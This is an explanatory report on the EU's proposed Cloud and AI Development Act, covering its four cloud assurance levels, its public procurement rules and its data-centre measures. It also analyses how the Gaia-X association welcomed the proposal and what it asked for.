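# How Gaia-X and European industry responded to the EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act

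## What the Act would require of cloud providers and public buyers

The Cloud and AI Development Act (the Act, or CADA) is a regulation that the European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposed on 3 June 2026. It mainly aims to expand data-centre capacity in the EU and to make public bodies less dependent on foreign companies for cloud computing (processing power, storage and software rented over a network). The Act would grade cloud services on four "assurance levels", from 1 (lowest) to 4 (highest), according to how much protection they offer against foreign control. Public bodies would have to buy services at the level that fits the risk of their work. Gaia-X, a European association that writes rules for trusted data and cloud services, welcomed the proposal on 12 June and offered its own label scheme as a practical way to carry it out.

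The Act is not yet law. The European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act*, a summary of the file, says it follows the ordinary legislative procedure, in which Parliament and the Council, made up of member states' governments, must both approve the same text. *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a briefing by Parliament's research service last updated on 18 November, still listed the Act as legislation in progress. Parliament had presented a report on it a week earlier, according to Euronews' *La UE quiere más soberanía en la nube y la IA* (2026). Companies have therefore been arguing over the rules in the Commission's June text, any of which may still change.

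### Why the Commission proposed it

The European Commission's case for the *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) starts from market share. In the explanatory memorandum, the Commission says that three non-EU hyperscalers, or very large cloud companies, control over 70% of the European cloud market. It does not name them, but in this debate the term usually means Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The share of EU providers fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has been flat since. The Commission does not explain in the memorandum how it measured these shares, so they are more reliable as a guide to the trend than as exact figures.

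The Commission sees two risks in this dependence. A foreign government's laws may oblige a provider to hand over data stored in Europe, and a decision taken abroad, such as an embargo or sanctions, could interrupt a service on which a European hospital or ministry relies. Both risks concern digital sovereignty, the ability of a state or organisation to control its data and keep its digital services running without depending on a foreign power or company. The large providers have already launched special versions of their services for European customers with these concerns. In recital 48 of the proposal, the Commission concludes that these versions leave the core problems unsolved, because foreign law still applies to the provider and someone abroad could still degrade or cut off the service.

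Mario Draghi recommended a cloud and AI act in his 2024 report on European competitiveness, and in December 2025 the Council asked for common criteria for sovereign cloud services. Some member states already have national criteria or are drafting them, and the Commission wants one set for the whole EU so that providers do not face a different test in every country. The Commission presented the Act as part of a Technological Sovereignty Package, together with a revised semiconductor law, the Chips Act 2.0.

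Apart from general and final provisions, the Act has three parts. Title II sets up research and development programmes around eight "grand challenges", which range from the energy use of data centres to frontier AI, meaning models at or beyond the current state of the art. Member states would have to adopt national cloud and AI strategies within a year. If at least three of them pool computing time for a frontier AI project that the Commission has recognised, the EU would at least match their contribution, as far as its own share of European supercomputing time allows. Title III covers data centres. Most of the dispute is about Title IV, "Autonomy", which contains the assurance levels and the buying rules.

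### Data centres

The Commission wants EU data-centre capacity to triple within five to seven years (2031 to 2033) and to match the EU's needs by 2035. Its target was more ambitious a few months earlier, in March 2026, when Executive Vice-President Virkkunen told Parliament on its behalf that the aim was to triple capacity by 2030 (Virkkunen, 2026, *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen*).

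The main instrument is the acceleration zone. Under Article 10, every member state where companies are deploying data-centre capacity must designate at least one within six months of the Act's entry into force. When choosing a site, governments must consider the power grid and network connections, the potential to reuse waste heat, and a preference for former industrial land over open country. They must also prevent speculators from reserving land or power in the zone to keep competitors out.

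Authorities carry out the planning and environmental assessments for a whole zone in advance and issue an "aggregated baseline permit", so a developer needs further permits only for what the baseline does not cover. Article 13 limits the permit procedure to 12 months from the day the developer submits a comprehensive application, and a single information point helps the developer with all authorisations. Recital 41 leaves grid connection permits outside the baseline permit, so a developer could have permission to build and still be waiting for electricity.

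Article 14 adds a status for individual sites. The Commission may designate a data centre as a strategic project if it meets at least two of five criteria:

- it supports essential public functions such as healthcare, research or public safety;
- it has highly sustainable or innovative features;
- it helps to keep the electricity grid stable;
- it uses chips, servers or quantum computers designed or made in the EU;
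- it relieves a major shortage of computing capacity in its area and contributes to the local economy.

The status makes EU funding easier to obtain, and member states may add subsidies of their own within the limits of state-aid law.

Articles 10 to 14 apply regardless of who owns the data centre. A US hyperscaler could therefore build in an acceleration zone on the same terms as a European company. That would add computing capacity in Europe without raising European providers' 15% market share, so the Act's measures to reduce dependence have to come from Title IV.

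### The four assurance levels

Annex II in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) lists the criteria for each level, and the table gives the main ones. Under Article 20, a service that fails any requirement of a lower level cannot qualify for a higher one. A "third country" is any country outside the EU, and third-country control means control of a provider by such a country or by a company established there.

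| Criterion | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Establishment | Provider in the EU | Provider and its subcontractors in the EU | As level 2 | As level 2 |
| Location of infrastructure and staff | Infrastructure in the EU unless the buyer requires otherwise; no rule on staff | Infrastructure and staff in the EU | As level 2 | As level 2 |
| Location of customer data | In the EU unless the buyer requires otherwise | As level 1 | As level 1 | In addition, data that a risk assessment identifies as sensitive stays in the EU without exception |
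| Citizenship of staff | No rule | EU citizens available if the buyer finds this necessary | EU citizens, with security clearance where appropriate | As level 3 |
| Technical support | From outside the EU only with safeguards | Only from within the EU | Only from within the EU, by EU residents and by outside firms free of third-country control | As level 3 |
| Cybersecurity certificate | None; the provider shows that it meets state-of-the-art standards | EU certificate, at least "substantial" | As level 2 | EU certificate, "high" |
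| Third-country control | Allowed, unless the home country makes providers report software flaws to its authorities before any known exploitation | Allowed, with safeguards against foreign access to data, disruption and foreign sanctions | Excluded, unless the Commission has admitted the home country under Article 18; then allowed with safeguards | Excluded |
| Foreign software | No rule | Allowed, with an inventory, blocks on remote interference, code audits and a migration plan | As level 2 | Excluded where a third country or a company there has effective control over the software |

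The ownership rules tighten most between levels 2 and 3. At level 2, a foreign-controlled provider can still qualify if it has legal, technical and organisational measures that stop its owner, and its owner's government, from reading customer data or interrupting the service. From level 3 upwards, foreign control disqualifies a provider, however good its safeguards, unless the Commission has issued a decision in favour of its home country. The corresponding change for software comes one level later. A provider at level 3 may run its service on foreign software if it has the required controls. At level 4, it must show that no third country, and no company established in one, has effective control over the design, development, maintenance and evolution of the software.

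The auditor determines whether a foreign party controls a provider, using a long list of evidence set out in Annex III. The auditor traces every shareholding to the ultimate owners. The provider must list anyone who directly or indirectly holds at least 5% of the capital or votes, and any owner with special rights, such as a veto over share transfers. A foreign investor with 6% must therefore be disclosed, but that stake alone does not give the investor control. The auditor also examines who appoints the board, who can block strategic decisions, and whether loans or very long supply contracts give an outsider similar control.

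The EU cybersecurity certificate in the table does not exist yet because the EU still has not adopted EUCS, the certification scheme for cloud services that its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has been working on. Until the EU adopts it, national certificates count. In a country without a national scheme, the provider must show that its service meets the highest cybersecurity standards under EU law.

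Servers must be located in the EU, but who made them or their chips does not affect the level, so a cloud service built entirely on American processors could reach level 4. Hardware origin matters only later, when buyers compare offers and may reward it as one of several factors.

The proposal also contains drafting errors. Annex II opens level 3 to some foreign-controlled providers "where the Commission has adopted an implementing act under Article 19". But Article 19 covers self-assessment for level 1 and gives the Commission no such power. The intended reference is evidently Article 18, on associated third countries. Annex III repeats the error. A contradiction over data may be harder to fix. At levels 2 and 3, the buyer may allow customer data to leave the EU, and the annexes define customer data to include data produced by using the service. But another criterion at the same levels forbids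 transferring such service-generated data outside the EU "in any case".

The criteria could change after the Act is adopted, so a company that reorganised itself to reach level 3 would have no guarantee that the requirements for that level would stay the same. The Commission would have to review Annexes II and III at least every 18 months. It could amend them by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within two months (or five, if either asks for more time).

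### From self-assessment to recognition

Under the European Commission's text, a provider can advertise a level only after a national authority has recognised that the service meets it. This recognition is valid across the EU. The competent authority is that of the member state where the provider has its main establishment, meaning the head office or registered office from which it exercises financial and operational control.

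For level 1, the provider assesses its own service against the criteria, then signs and publishes an "EU statement of conformity". By signing, it takes legal responsibility for the claim. If the provider is a small or medium-sized company, every member state automatically recognises the statement, with no further steps. A larger company has to send the statement and supporting evidence to its national authority and wait for a decision.

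For levels 2, 3 and 4, the provider must first hire an independent auditor at its own expense. The auditor must not sell the provider related non-audit services in the year before or the year after the audit, and its fee must not depend on the result. It also must not have audited the same provider under the Act in the previous ten years, though it may carry out the yearly review of its own audit. The auditor gets access to premises, data and source code, and issues a "positive" or "negative" opinion. If the opinion is positive, the provider can apply for recognition.

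The national authority then has 60 days to examine the evidence. If it is satisfied, it sends a draft decision to the authorities of all other member states, which have another 60 days to object or ask for clarification. If none does, the draft counts as accepted and the authority adopts it. If nobody suspends or disputes the procedure, it takes up to 120 days from the moment the authority accepts the application, plus the time for the audit.

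Delays can arise at two points. The authority may stop the clock while it waits for missing information, normally for no more than 30 days in total. If another country's authority objects, the first has 15 days to decide whether to keep its draft or drop it. If it keeps the draft, the objecting authority can take the matter to the Commission, whose decision is binding. Article 17 sets no deadline for that decision, so a contested application could stay open for a long time. The right to object matters because the country where a provider has its head office handles its application. A country with the European headquarters of several hyperscalers would assess all of them, and the 60-day review lets other countries challenge a lenient interpretation before it binds them.

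Recognised services go into a public register that the Commission maintains. The provider must then report any material change, such as a new shareholder, and have its audit reviewed every year. The authority can withdraw recognition if the provider supplied misleading information. Member states set the penalties, and customers can claim compensation for losses caused by an infringement.

### Associated third countries

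Article 18 is the only way for a foreign-controlled provider to reach level 3. It allows the Commission to name a non-EU country as an "associated third country", after which companies under the control of that country, or of firms established there, may apply for a level 3 audit. The country has to meet all six of these conditions:

1. It has an adequacy decision, the Commission's formal finding that a country protects personal data to a standard comparable with the EU's.
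2. It has no measures that would let it use its control over a provider to obtain non-personal data in conflict with the EU's rules on lawful access.
3. It has no measures to make a provider degrade or interrupt a service, or to make it apply sanctions and embargoes that have no legitimate basis in EU or member-state law.
4. It has no measures to hold back state-of-the-art technology and services from the provider's customers.
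5. It keeps its market open to cloud services from the EU.
6. It gives EU-controlled cloud services equivalent access to its own public contracts.

The first four conditions follow from the risks that the Commission describes. The last two concern trade, so a country that poses no danger to European data could still fail because it favours its own companies in public tenders. This mix of security and reciprocity is one reason both sides argue over the article.

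The Commission has not said which countries would qualify. While preparing the Act, it discussed its options with Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, among others, which shows some interest but does not commit it to anything. The second and third conditions look difficult for the United States to meet, judging by the Commission's memorandum, which describes the large incumbents as subject to foreign laws that mandate data access and transfer. The first condition would also need checking, since recital 61 requires the Commission to check whether an adequacy decision covers a whole country or only certain sectors or certified organisations.

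Even with a favourable decision, the provider would have to pass the audit and prove that it has the safeguards, and it could not qualify for level 4. The Commission would have to suspend, amend or repeal the decision if the country no longer met the conditions.

### What public bodies would have to buy

Everything described so far would be voluntary for providers. The pressure on them would come from the buying rules, which would bind both contracting authorities (public bodies that buy under procurement law) and the EU's own institutions.

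Under Article 29, each member state must first carry out a risk assessment within a year of the Act's entry into force, and repeat it at least every two years. The state must identify the public activities that use cloud services and contribute to "the preservation of public order". These may lie in the sectors that EU cybersecurity law (the NIS2 Directive) already treats as critical, or in national and internal security, border management, defence, justice and law enforcement. For each activity, the government decides whether level 2, 3 or 4 is appropriate, considering how sensitive the data are and what would happen if a foreign state gained access to them or the service stopped. The Commission prescribes the method, receives the results within three months, and can impose another level if it finds the government's choice inadequate. If an assessment requires a public body to leave its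 current cloud service, the body has at most 12 months to move.

Article 30 turns the assessment into a duty to buy accordingly. For activities on the government's list, authorities may procure only services with recognition at level 2, 3 or 4. For all others the minimum is level 1. There are three exceptions, which an authority may use only exceptionally and with proper justification:

- no recognised service can supply what it needs, no reasonable alternative exists, and the authority has not written the tender so narrowly as to cause the problem itself;
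- it ran a similar tender within the past year and received no suitable bids;
- following the rules would mean buying at disproportionate cost.

The Commission does not define "disproportionate" in the article. The definition matters a good deal because an authority that already has all its systems with one hyperscaler can nearly always show that moving is expensive.

The EU has promised foreign companies access to its public contracts under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Government Procurement, which permits restrictions necessary to protect public order. Recital 64 relies on this exception, which is why the stricter levels apply only where a government has found that public order is at stake. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), a report on Title IV from the think tank Open Future, Zuzanna Warso and Kristina Irion object to this threshold. They argue that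 the Commission presents dependence on foreign providers as a question of sovereignty but addresses it with information security tools, and they expect the Act to preserve the status quo.

The proposal at least partly supports them. Any activity that a government leaves off its list stays at level 1, which a foreign-controlled provider can reach by assessing itself, and the Commission writes in recital 52 that most public services would not need the highest levels. As a check, the Commission could overrule the level a government has set for an activity, but it is unclear whether it could add an activity that the government never listed.

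Private companies face no such duty for now. Under Article 31, firms in the most critical NIS2 sectors, such as energy and banking, may carry out similar assessments voluntarily. The Commission could later make the assessments compulsory by delegated act if specific circumstances justify it and after consulting the member states. It could then also prescribe what the companies must do about the risks. The Commission expects some effect even without compulsion, because regulated industries tend to copy the requirements of public buyers (recital 66).

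Article 32 requires authorities buying innovative cloud services or AI systems to also give bidders credit for "Union added value", meaning their contribution to a European cloud and AI industry, for example through software or hardware designed in the EU or technology from EU-funded research. These criteria must remain "ancillary and not decisive in the award of the contract", and Recital 67 suggests a ceiling of 15 points out of 120, or 12.5%. But if two bidders are ten points apart on price and quality, 15 points for European content can still reverse their order. The Commission has not explained how an authority would prevent this.

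Under Article 33, member states would have to aim to award at least 25% of their cloud and AI procurement to innovative small and medium-sized companies. They would have to plan for this target in their national strategies and report each year on how such companies fare, but they would face no penalty for missing it.

Title IV would also let public bodies share spare cloud capacity with each other at cost through a "EuroCloud Federation". The Commission could act as a central purchaser for national authorities that want more bargaining power. Governments would have to encourage the use of open-source software, whose code anyone may inspect and reuse.

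The timetable is tight. The Act would apply one year after it enters into force, and the same day is the deadline for naming national authorities and for the first risk assessments. If a government named its authority only on that day, its public bodies would have to use recognised services immediately, but recognising a larger provider can take 120 days. For some months, the register could list almost only small firms, which are recognised automatically at level 1, and buyers who need anything else would have to rely on the exceptions. The deadline for acceleration zones falls too early, six months before the Act applies.

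### An example with three bidders

Suppose a government's risk assessment puts the tax office's records at level 3, and three firms bid for the contract. The first is the EU subsidiary of a US cloud company and runs its parent's software. The second has European owners but runs its service on software licensed from a US company. The third also has European owners, and all its software is under European control. The table is based on an interpretation of Annex II and covers only the criteria on third-country control and foreign software, so "passes" means only that these two criteria would not exclude the bidder.

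| Bidder | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-owned firm with an EU subsidiary | Control: passes if US law has no duty to report unexploited flaws. Software: no rule | Control: passes if its safeguards hold. Software: passes with controls | Control: fails, unless the US becomes an associated third country. Software: passes with controls | Control: fails. Software: fails |
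| EU-owned firm with licensed US software | Control: passes. Software: no rule | Control: passes. Software: passes with controls | Control: passes. Software: passes with controls | Control: passes. Software: fails |
| EU-owned firm with software under European control | Control: passes. Software: no rule | Control: passes. Software: passes | Control: passes. Software: passes | Control: passes. Software: passes |

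The US-owned firm cannot qualify at level 3, however it engineers its service, because of who owns it. Its chances at level 2 are harder to judge. Annex II admits it if its safeguards work, but the evidence that the European Commission lists in Annex III has to show that the provider is unable "legally, technically and operationally" to comply with a foreign request for customer data. A subsidiary whose parent writes the software and the updates may struggle to prove that, and recital 48 suggests that the Commission does not think today's special European versions would succeed. Annex III also lists a Commission decision on the home country as evidence for any foreign-controlled provider, not only at level 3. Read literally, this would exclude the US-owned firm from level 2 as well, which contradicts the plain meaning of Annex II. Auditors would probably not read it that way, because Annex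 III is only indicative, but lawmakers could remove the doubt with a few words.

The EU-owned firm with US software qualifies for the tax office's contract, but it depends partly on its supplier to do so. It needs an inventory of all its software components and must block any remote function through which someone could tamper with the service, including during updates. The auditor must be able to inspect the source code of the security-relevant parts, which requires the US company's permission. The firm must also have a tested plan for switching to other software if the supplier fails or a foreign government imposes restrictions. If a long-term supply agreement, combined with structural links between the two companies, gives the supplier as much influence over the firm as a shareholder would have, the auditor may find that the firm is under third-country control. It would then fail at level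 3 despite its European owners. Under a note in Annex III, a joint venture between an EU company and a foreign one "can qualify for this level". The note doesn't name the level, but it follows a list that mentions level 3.

Only the firm with software under European control could go on to level 4, and its row in the table rests on a strong assumption. Modern cloud services contain many open-source components, some of which have their main developers or governing foundation outside the EU. At level 4, the test of effective control also covers who can influence a component's technical development, its maintenance priorities and how its security flaws are fixed. A European company could therefore fail because of a component it took from elsewhere, even if it wrote the rest of its code itself.

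The tax office can therefore choose only between the two EU-owned firms. If the service counts as innovative, the firm with European software could gain up to 15 of 120 points for Union added value, and the other would have to make up the difference on price or quality. If neither submits a suitable bid and the office tenders again within a year, it may use the exception for failed tenders, and the contract could then go to the US-owned firm.

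## What Gaia-X welcomed and what it asked for

Gaia-X (2026) welcomed the Act in a press release on 12 June and set out its views at greater length in a position paper, *Why the Cloud and AI Development Act Needs Trust, Governance and Interoperability*. Its requests mostly concern what authorities do once the Act is law, specifically how strictly they apply the four assurance levels and whether they take Gaia-X's own label scheme as a model. Gaia-X did not ask for changes to any particular article of the Act in either document.

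### An association that writes rules

Gaia-X began as a Franco-German government project. It started in the summer of 2019, according to the online encyclopaedia article *GAIA X*, and a joint press release followed that October. The Spanish newspaper Toledodiario names the ministers Peter Altmaier of Germany and Bruno Le Maire of France as particular backers. Gaia-X is now the Gaia-X European Association for Data and Cloud AISBL, an international non-profit association under Belgian law with its seat in Brussels. It has no shareholders, and its members elect the board for two-year terms.

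Gaia-X's members include cloud providers, industrial companies, small firms, public administrations and research institutes. Governments also formally advise it through a Governmental Advisory Board. In April 2026, Gaia-X reported that the member states on this board had unanimously backed a shift from developing data spaces to getting them into wide use. In a data space, organisations exchange data under common rules while each keeps control of its own.

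Gaia-X says on its homepage that its mission is to create a de facto standard by developing specifications, rules, policies and a way to verify that participants follow them. It does not sell storage or computing power. El Español's *Gaia-X relega su gran promesa de interconectar los espacios de datos* (2026) reports that the association once aspired to build a large federated cloud, and later settled for a common framework for exchanging data. In a federated cloud, many independent providers follow the same rules, so a customer can combine their services or move between them. The idea appealed to Europe, which had many smaller providers and no hyperscaler of its own. It also avoided a conflict with Gaia-X's member cloud companies, which would hardly have welcomed another competitor.

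A company can ignore a voluntary standard without consequence unless its customers ask for it. Gaia-X cannot make customers ask, but the Act could, because it would oblige public bodies to buy services that meet set criteria.

### The dispute over American and Chinese members

Gaia-X also admitted companies from outside Europe, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google from the United States and Huawei and Alibaba from China. Critics thought this defeated the purpose, because the companies Europe wanted to depend on less would help write the rules meant to reduce that dependence. They could afford to send experts to every working group, push for criteria their existing products already met, and then advertise those products as approved by a European body.

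In November 2021 the French provider Scaleway, a founding member of Gaia-X, announced it was leaving. *GAIA X* also records delays caused by infighting between corporate members, and disappointment among company and government participants.

Gaia-X responded by letting companies headquartered outside Europe contribute to its work but not sit on its board, which takes the decisions. Only organisations with their worldwide headquarters in Europe may stand for election to the board. There was also a practical argument for admitting the hyperscalers. Most European customers already used them, so a standard for moving data between providers would be of little use to those customers if the largest providers stayed outside it.

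The board rule addresses only part of the criticism, since members can influence a technical standard in working groups long before a board votes on it. But Scaleway's departure and the delays do not prove that foreign members weakened the rules. European members had conflicting commercial interests, and infighting among them could also have slowed the work.

The old dispute is relevant to Gaia-X's position in 2026 because the Act raises a similar question about whether ownership should disqualify a provider or whether safeguards are enough. Gaia-X has members on both sides, so it has good reason to be careful about its answer.

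### What Gaia-X praised

In its press release, Gaia-X explicitly welcomes three parts of the proposal: the EU-wide framework of assurance levels, the rules for public buyers, and the Cloud and AI Leadership Initiatives, which are the Act's research and innovation programmes. Gaia-X writes that together they show Europe is moving from ambition to implementation. It does not discuss how any of them would work. For example, the rules for public buyers have exceptions that could let an authority stay with its current hyperscaler on grounds of cost, and Gaia-X does not say whether it finds these exceptions too wide.

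In its position paper, Gaia-X welcomes the framework, which would give public bodies and companies across the EU their first shared way to assess how sovereign a cloud service is. It also approves of the weight the Act gives to "operational autonomy", the ability to keep a service running without outside permission.

To show why the Act is needed, Gaia-X states that three US hyperscalers control close to 65% of "the global and European cloud market", and that 70% of AI foundation models (large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks) since 2017 come from the United States. It gives no source for either number. The 65% is lower than the Commission's figure of over 70% for the European market, and a single percentage for both the world and Europe is hard to interpret because the two markets differ in size and local competitors. Both figures still show that three companies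 hold most of the market, and Gaia-X's argument doesn't depend on the exact share.

Ulrich Ahle, then Gaia-X's chief executive, summed up its approach as "trusted interdependence", which he contrasted with isolation. Under this approach, organisations keep control of their own data and services while they take part in open networks with others. The phrase fits Ahle's background in connecting companies' data systems. He took over in November 2023, and Gaia-X noted when it appointed him that he had run a manufacturing and systems integration business in Germany for the IT company Atos and was a founder of the International Data Spaces Association.

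The phrase is less clear as a position on the Act, because Ahle did not say which countries or owners count as trusted. It could describe a network of European companies that trust each other, or one that includes American companies under strict conditions.

### The argument that AI needs data as well as computing power

Much of the position paper is about data sharing between organisations, which the Act deals with only indirectly. Gaia-X argues that the debate on AI concentrates on models, chips and data centres, although companies also need access to other organisations' data. To use that data, companies have to find it, check where it comes from, know what they may do with it and trust the partner supplying it. Building new data centres will not make organisations share data if they do not trust each other.

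Gaia-X would judge Europe's digital policy by whether it makes it possible to exchange data across borders, rather than by the number of data centres or models. It gives the examples of a doctor in Warsaw who needs a patient's records from a hospital in Lyon, and a small manufacturer in Bavaria that wants to send production data to a logistics company in Rotterdam without giving away its intellectual property.

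The argument is plausible for industrial AI. A model that predicts when a machine will fail needs records from many similar machines, which usually belong to different companies. The argument applies less well to general-purpose language models, which developers train largely on text from the internet and which need enormous computing power. Gaia-X offers no evidence on which shortage holds European companies back more, and it probably varies by industry.

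It is also unclear what lawmakers should do about it in this Act, since Gaia-X proposes no new provision on data and other EU laws already govern much of the sharing it describes. The doctor's case, for instance, falls under the European Health Data Space Regulation, adopted in 2025. But the argument moves the discussion towards data spaces, where Gaia-X has more experience than it has with the ownership of cloud providers.

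Its main example is Catena-X, a data-sharing network for the car industry that connects BMW, Volkswagen, Mercedes-Benz and their suppliers. Gaia-X says the network applies Gaia-X governance and trust principles. Carmakers and suppliers need to share parts data among many companies, some of which compete with each other, so they benefit from common rules about who may see what. Catena-X is good evidence that large companies will accept such rules. But it provides little evidence about the Act's assurance levels, because a network can have excellent rules for exchanging data and still run on cloud services under foreign control.

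Gaia-X also lists the Mobility Data Space, Health-X for healthcare, Agri-Gaia for farming and Structura-X, a group of European cloud providers. It gives no usage figures for these four, so the evidence for its claim that all this is "already happening at scale" comes mainly from the car industry.

### How the Trust Framework works

Gaia-X's practical tool is its Trust Framework, a set of rules with software that checks whether a company or service follows them. The framework is built from verifiable credentials, which are digital files containing a statement and the signature of whoever made it. A computer can read the statement and check the signature, so nobody has to phone the issuer or open a PDF.

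Suppose a hosting company in Lyon wants to show a city government that its storage service keeps customer data in the EU. In simplified form, the process looks like this:

1. The company proves its identity. It gets a digital certificate from a trust service provider, a firm that checks who its customers are before it issues one. A trusted source, such as an official business register, confirms the company's registration number.
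2. The company describes its service in a standard format, including where the data centres are and which Gaia-X criteria it meets. It signs this file with a secret digital key that only it holds.
3. Where the rules require more than the company's own word, an approved assessment body provides evidence, such as a certificate for the security standard ISO 27001.
4. The company sends everything to a Gaia-X Digital Clearing House, an online checking service. The software tests whether the signatures are genuine, whether the signers are on Gaia-X's list of accepted "trust anchors", and whether any required information is missing. If all is in order, the clearing house issues a signed credential of its own.
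5. The city's purchasing system reads that credential. It checks that the clearing house really signed it, that nobody has changed it since and that it has not expired.

The credentials are linked, so the city's software can follow them from the service to the company behind it and on to the ISO certificate. If the company replaced "Lyon" with "Paris" in the signed file, the signature would no longer match and the check would fail.

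The signature does not prove that the statement is true. If the company lied about its data centres in step 2 and nobody inspected them, the software would pass on the false statement. Gaia-X's rulebook, the Compliance Document, therefore distinguishes between criteria that a provider may declare for itself and criteria that need certification. A credential's value to a buyer depends on whether its claims were self-declared or certified.

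The same limit would apply under the Act. An auditor would still have to judge whether a provider is under third-country control, which is the difficult part of the assessment. A credential could then carry the auditor's conclusion to buyers in all member states and stop working if an authority withdrew its recognition. That would be useful, particularly for public bodies with hundreds of cloud contracts.

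The latest version of the framework could in principle accommodate the Act's levels. At its 2025 summit, Gaia-X launched the "Danube" release, which includes Trust Framework 3.0 and lets industries and regions add their own rules. Gaia-X calls this "bring your own rules" (InfoQ, 2026). Christoph Strnadl of Gaia-X told InfoQ that users can automate governance rules and adapt them to a sector or region while their systems remain interoperable. Someone could therefore write the Act's criteria as an additional set of rules and use the existing software to check the paperwork.

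Frequent changes to the Compliance Document may be a problem for public buyers. Its changelog lists seven releases between April 2024 and May 2026. A young scheme has to correct mistakes, but a tender that requires "Gaia-X compliance" would need to name the version. A provider would also want to know how long its credentials stay valid after a new release.

### What Gaia-X asked for

Gaia-X wants the criteria at each of the Act's levels to be "clear, auditable and consistently enforced". Otherwise, it argues, buyers will learn nothing meaningful from the levels. Few people would disagree, and Gaia-X gives no example of a criterion that falls short. It could have cited the annexes, which contain contradictory rules on whether data produced by using a service may leave the EU. Auditors in two countries could reach opposite conclusions and both cite the text in support. Careful enforcement would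 not fix this, so lawmakers would have to change the wording.

The Gaia-X paper warns of "sovereignty washing", presenting a service as sovereign although the foreign dependence remains. Gaia-X sees this risk if the lower assurance levels are ambiguous, but does not say what the ambiguity is. For example, a US-owned company that had reached level 1 by assessing itself could truthfully advertise its place in the EU's sovereignty framework while its parent company still controlled the software and remained subject to US law. Many buyers would see the EU's name and not look up what level 1 requires. Vague criteria would do more damage at level 2, which governments would use for activities that affect public order.

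Gaia-X says its label scheme offers "concrete lessons" for avoiding this, but doesn't say what they are. Its own lowest level has a similar weakness. According to Gaia-X's 2024 summary of its rules, customers at Gaia-X Label level 1 rely on declarations that the parties follow European data protection rules, and impartial third parties verify the cybersecurity criteria only from level 2. Self-declaration makes a scheme affordable for small providers, which is presumably why both Gaia-X and the Commission use it at their lowest levels. The warning would have been more helpful if Gaia-X had suggested a remedy, such as banning the word "sovereign" in advertising for level 1 services.

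Gaia-X also asks for interoperability to cover the assurance schemes and "market signals" that buyers use to judge a service, as well as the technology. A provider that has already passed a demanding national audit should not have to prove the same things again for every new label. Gaia-X tries to follow this principle in its own Compliance Document, which refers to eight existing schemes, including France's SecNumCloud, Germany's C5 catalogue for cloud security, and TISAX, the car industry's information security assessment.

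How much the EU would have to concede depends on what "work together" means. A common file format that lets one computer system read several kinds of certificate would be easy to adopt and uncontroversial. If national authorities had to accept a Gaia-X Label as proof that a service meets one of the Act's criteria, a private association would be taking over part of a public decision. The national cybersecurity certificates that the Act would accept for now do not establish who controls a provider.

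Finally, Gaia-X presents itself as "a natural reference point for implementation" and as the most advanced working forerunner of the Act's framework. It bases this partly on the European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework*, a set of criteria published on 20 October 2025 that refers to Gaia-X. Gaia-X said at the time that the reference confirmed its role in shaping Europe's approach to sovereign cloud services.

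The document's reference to Gaia-X is modest. In the introduction, the European Commission says the document's objectives draw on European initiatives "such as" Gaia-X's policy rules and architecture. It also names a catalogue from CIGREF, an association of large French companies that use digital technology, along with the EU's cybersecurity rules and lessons from national strategies such as France's. The Commission wrote the document for its own purchase of cloud services, and the SEAL levels in it are separate from the Act's assurance levels. The reference shows that Commission officials knew Gaia-X's work and found it useful in 2025, but it does not commit the Commission to using Gaia-X for the Act.

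Gaia-X also supports its claim by saying that both schemes follow the same logic of graduated, verifiable levels, but so do many other certification schemes. Gaia-X has three label levels and the Act has four assurance levels, and the position paper has no table showing which correspond. An official who wanted to use Gaia-X as a reference point would first need that comparison.

### No clear answer on foreign ownership

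The dispute over the Act is largely about Article 18 and the exclusion of foreign-controlled providers from levels 3 and 4. Gaia-X takes no explicit position on either. It does not say that the exclusion goes too far or should start at level 2, or that the Commission should admit any particular country.

Some of Gaia-X's language favours a strict approach. Its press release describes its mission as helping to reduce dependency on "third-country providers and non-EU control points", and its position paper refers to strategic dependence on providers outside European control. Other passages, such as the phrase "trusted interdependence", point towards safeguards and cooperation. In a statement on a joint French and German paper about digital sovereignty, online by 19 June, Gaia-X writes that sovereignty is "not only about ownership" but also about control, portability, transparency and trust.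 It approves of the two governments' view that Europe can cooperate with trusted international partners as long as it can enforce its own rules and reduce harmful dependencies.

The phrase "not only" leaves room for ownership to matter, so the sentence is compatible with both positions on the exclusion. A supporter could accept it and add that ownership is a necessary condition, while an opponent could quote it as evidence that Gaia-X prefers to judge what a provider can do.

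Gaia-X is stricter in its own scheme. According to its 2024 summary, a provider had to have its headquarters and main establishments in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) to obtain Gaia-X Label level 3, the highest level. A US company could not obtain that label in its own name, however good its safeguards. Gaia-X therefore accepts in principle that a provider's origin can disqualify it from the highest level, but it did not say the same about the Act.

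Gaia-X's membership probably explains some of this caution. The association once lost a founding member amid arguments over foreign influence, and it has little to gain from reopening them. More charitably, it may see its job as making any set of rules workable and leave political choices to politicians. Either way, its June texts offer no guidance to lawmakers who want to amend the ownership criteria.

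### Results and promises

Gaia-X supports its offer with figures that differ in kind. The table separates what existed in June 2026 from what was still to come.

| Figure | What it counts | Status in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| More than 200 | Member organisations of Gaia-X | Existing |
| Around 190 to 200 | Organisations taking part in Catena-X | Existing |
| About 1,000 | Companies in Catena-X's "activation pipeline" | Expected |
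| Up to 3,000 | Cloud services that CISPE has committed to bring into line with Gaia-X's rules | Promised, without a minimum or a date |

The figure of "more than 200" members may mean that membership has fallen. In a Spanish-language brochure from April 2025, Gaia-X reported more than 250 members from 25 countries, along with 24 national and regional hubs and over 170 use cases. "More than 200" could still mean 250, but organisations rarely use a lower round number when a higher one is true.

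The 3,000 services are the most impressive figure but also the least certain, because CISPE, an association of European cloud infrastructure providers, committed to "up to" 3,000 and could technically keep its word with far fewer. Gaia-X writes that the commitment demonstrates a move from design to market deployment, but it only demonstrates an intention. Better evidence of deployment is that Gaia-X and CISPE had by then opened a catalogue of labelled services, and the first providers had reached Gaia-X Label level 3.

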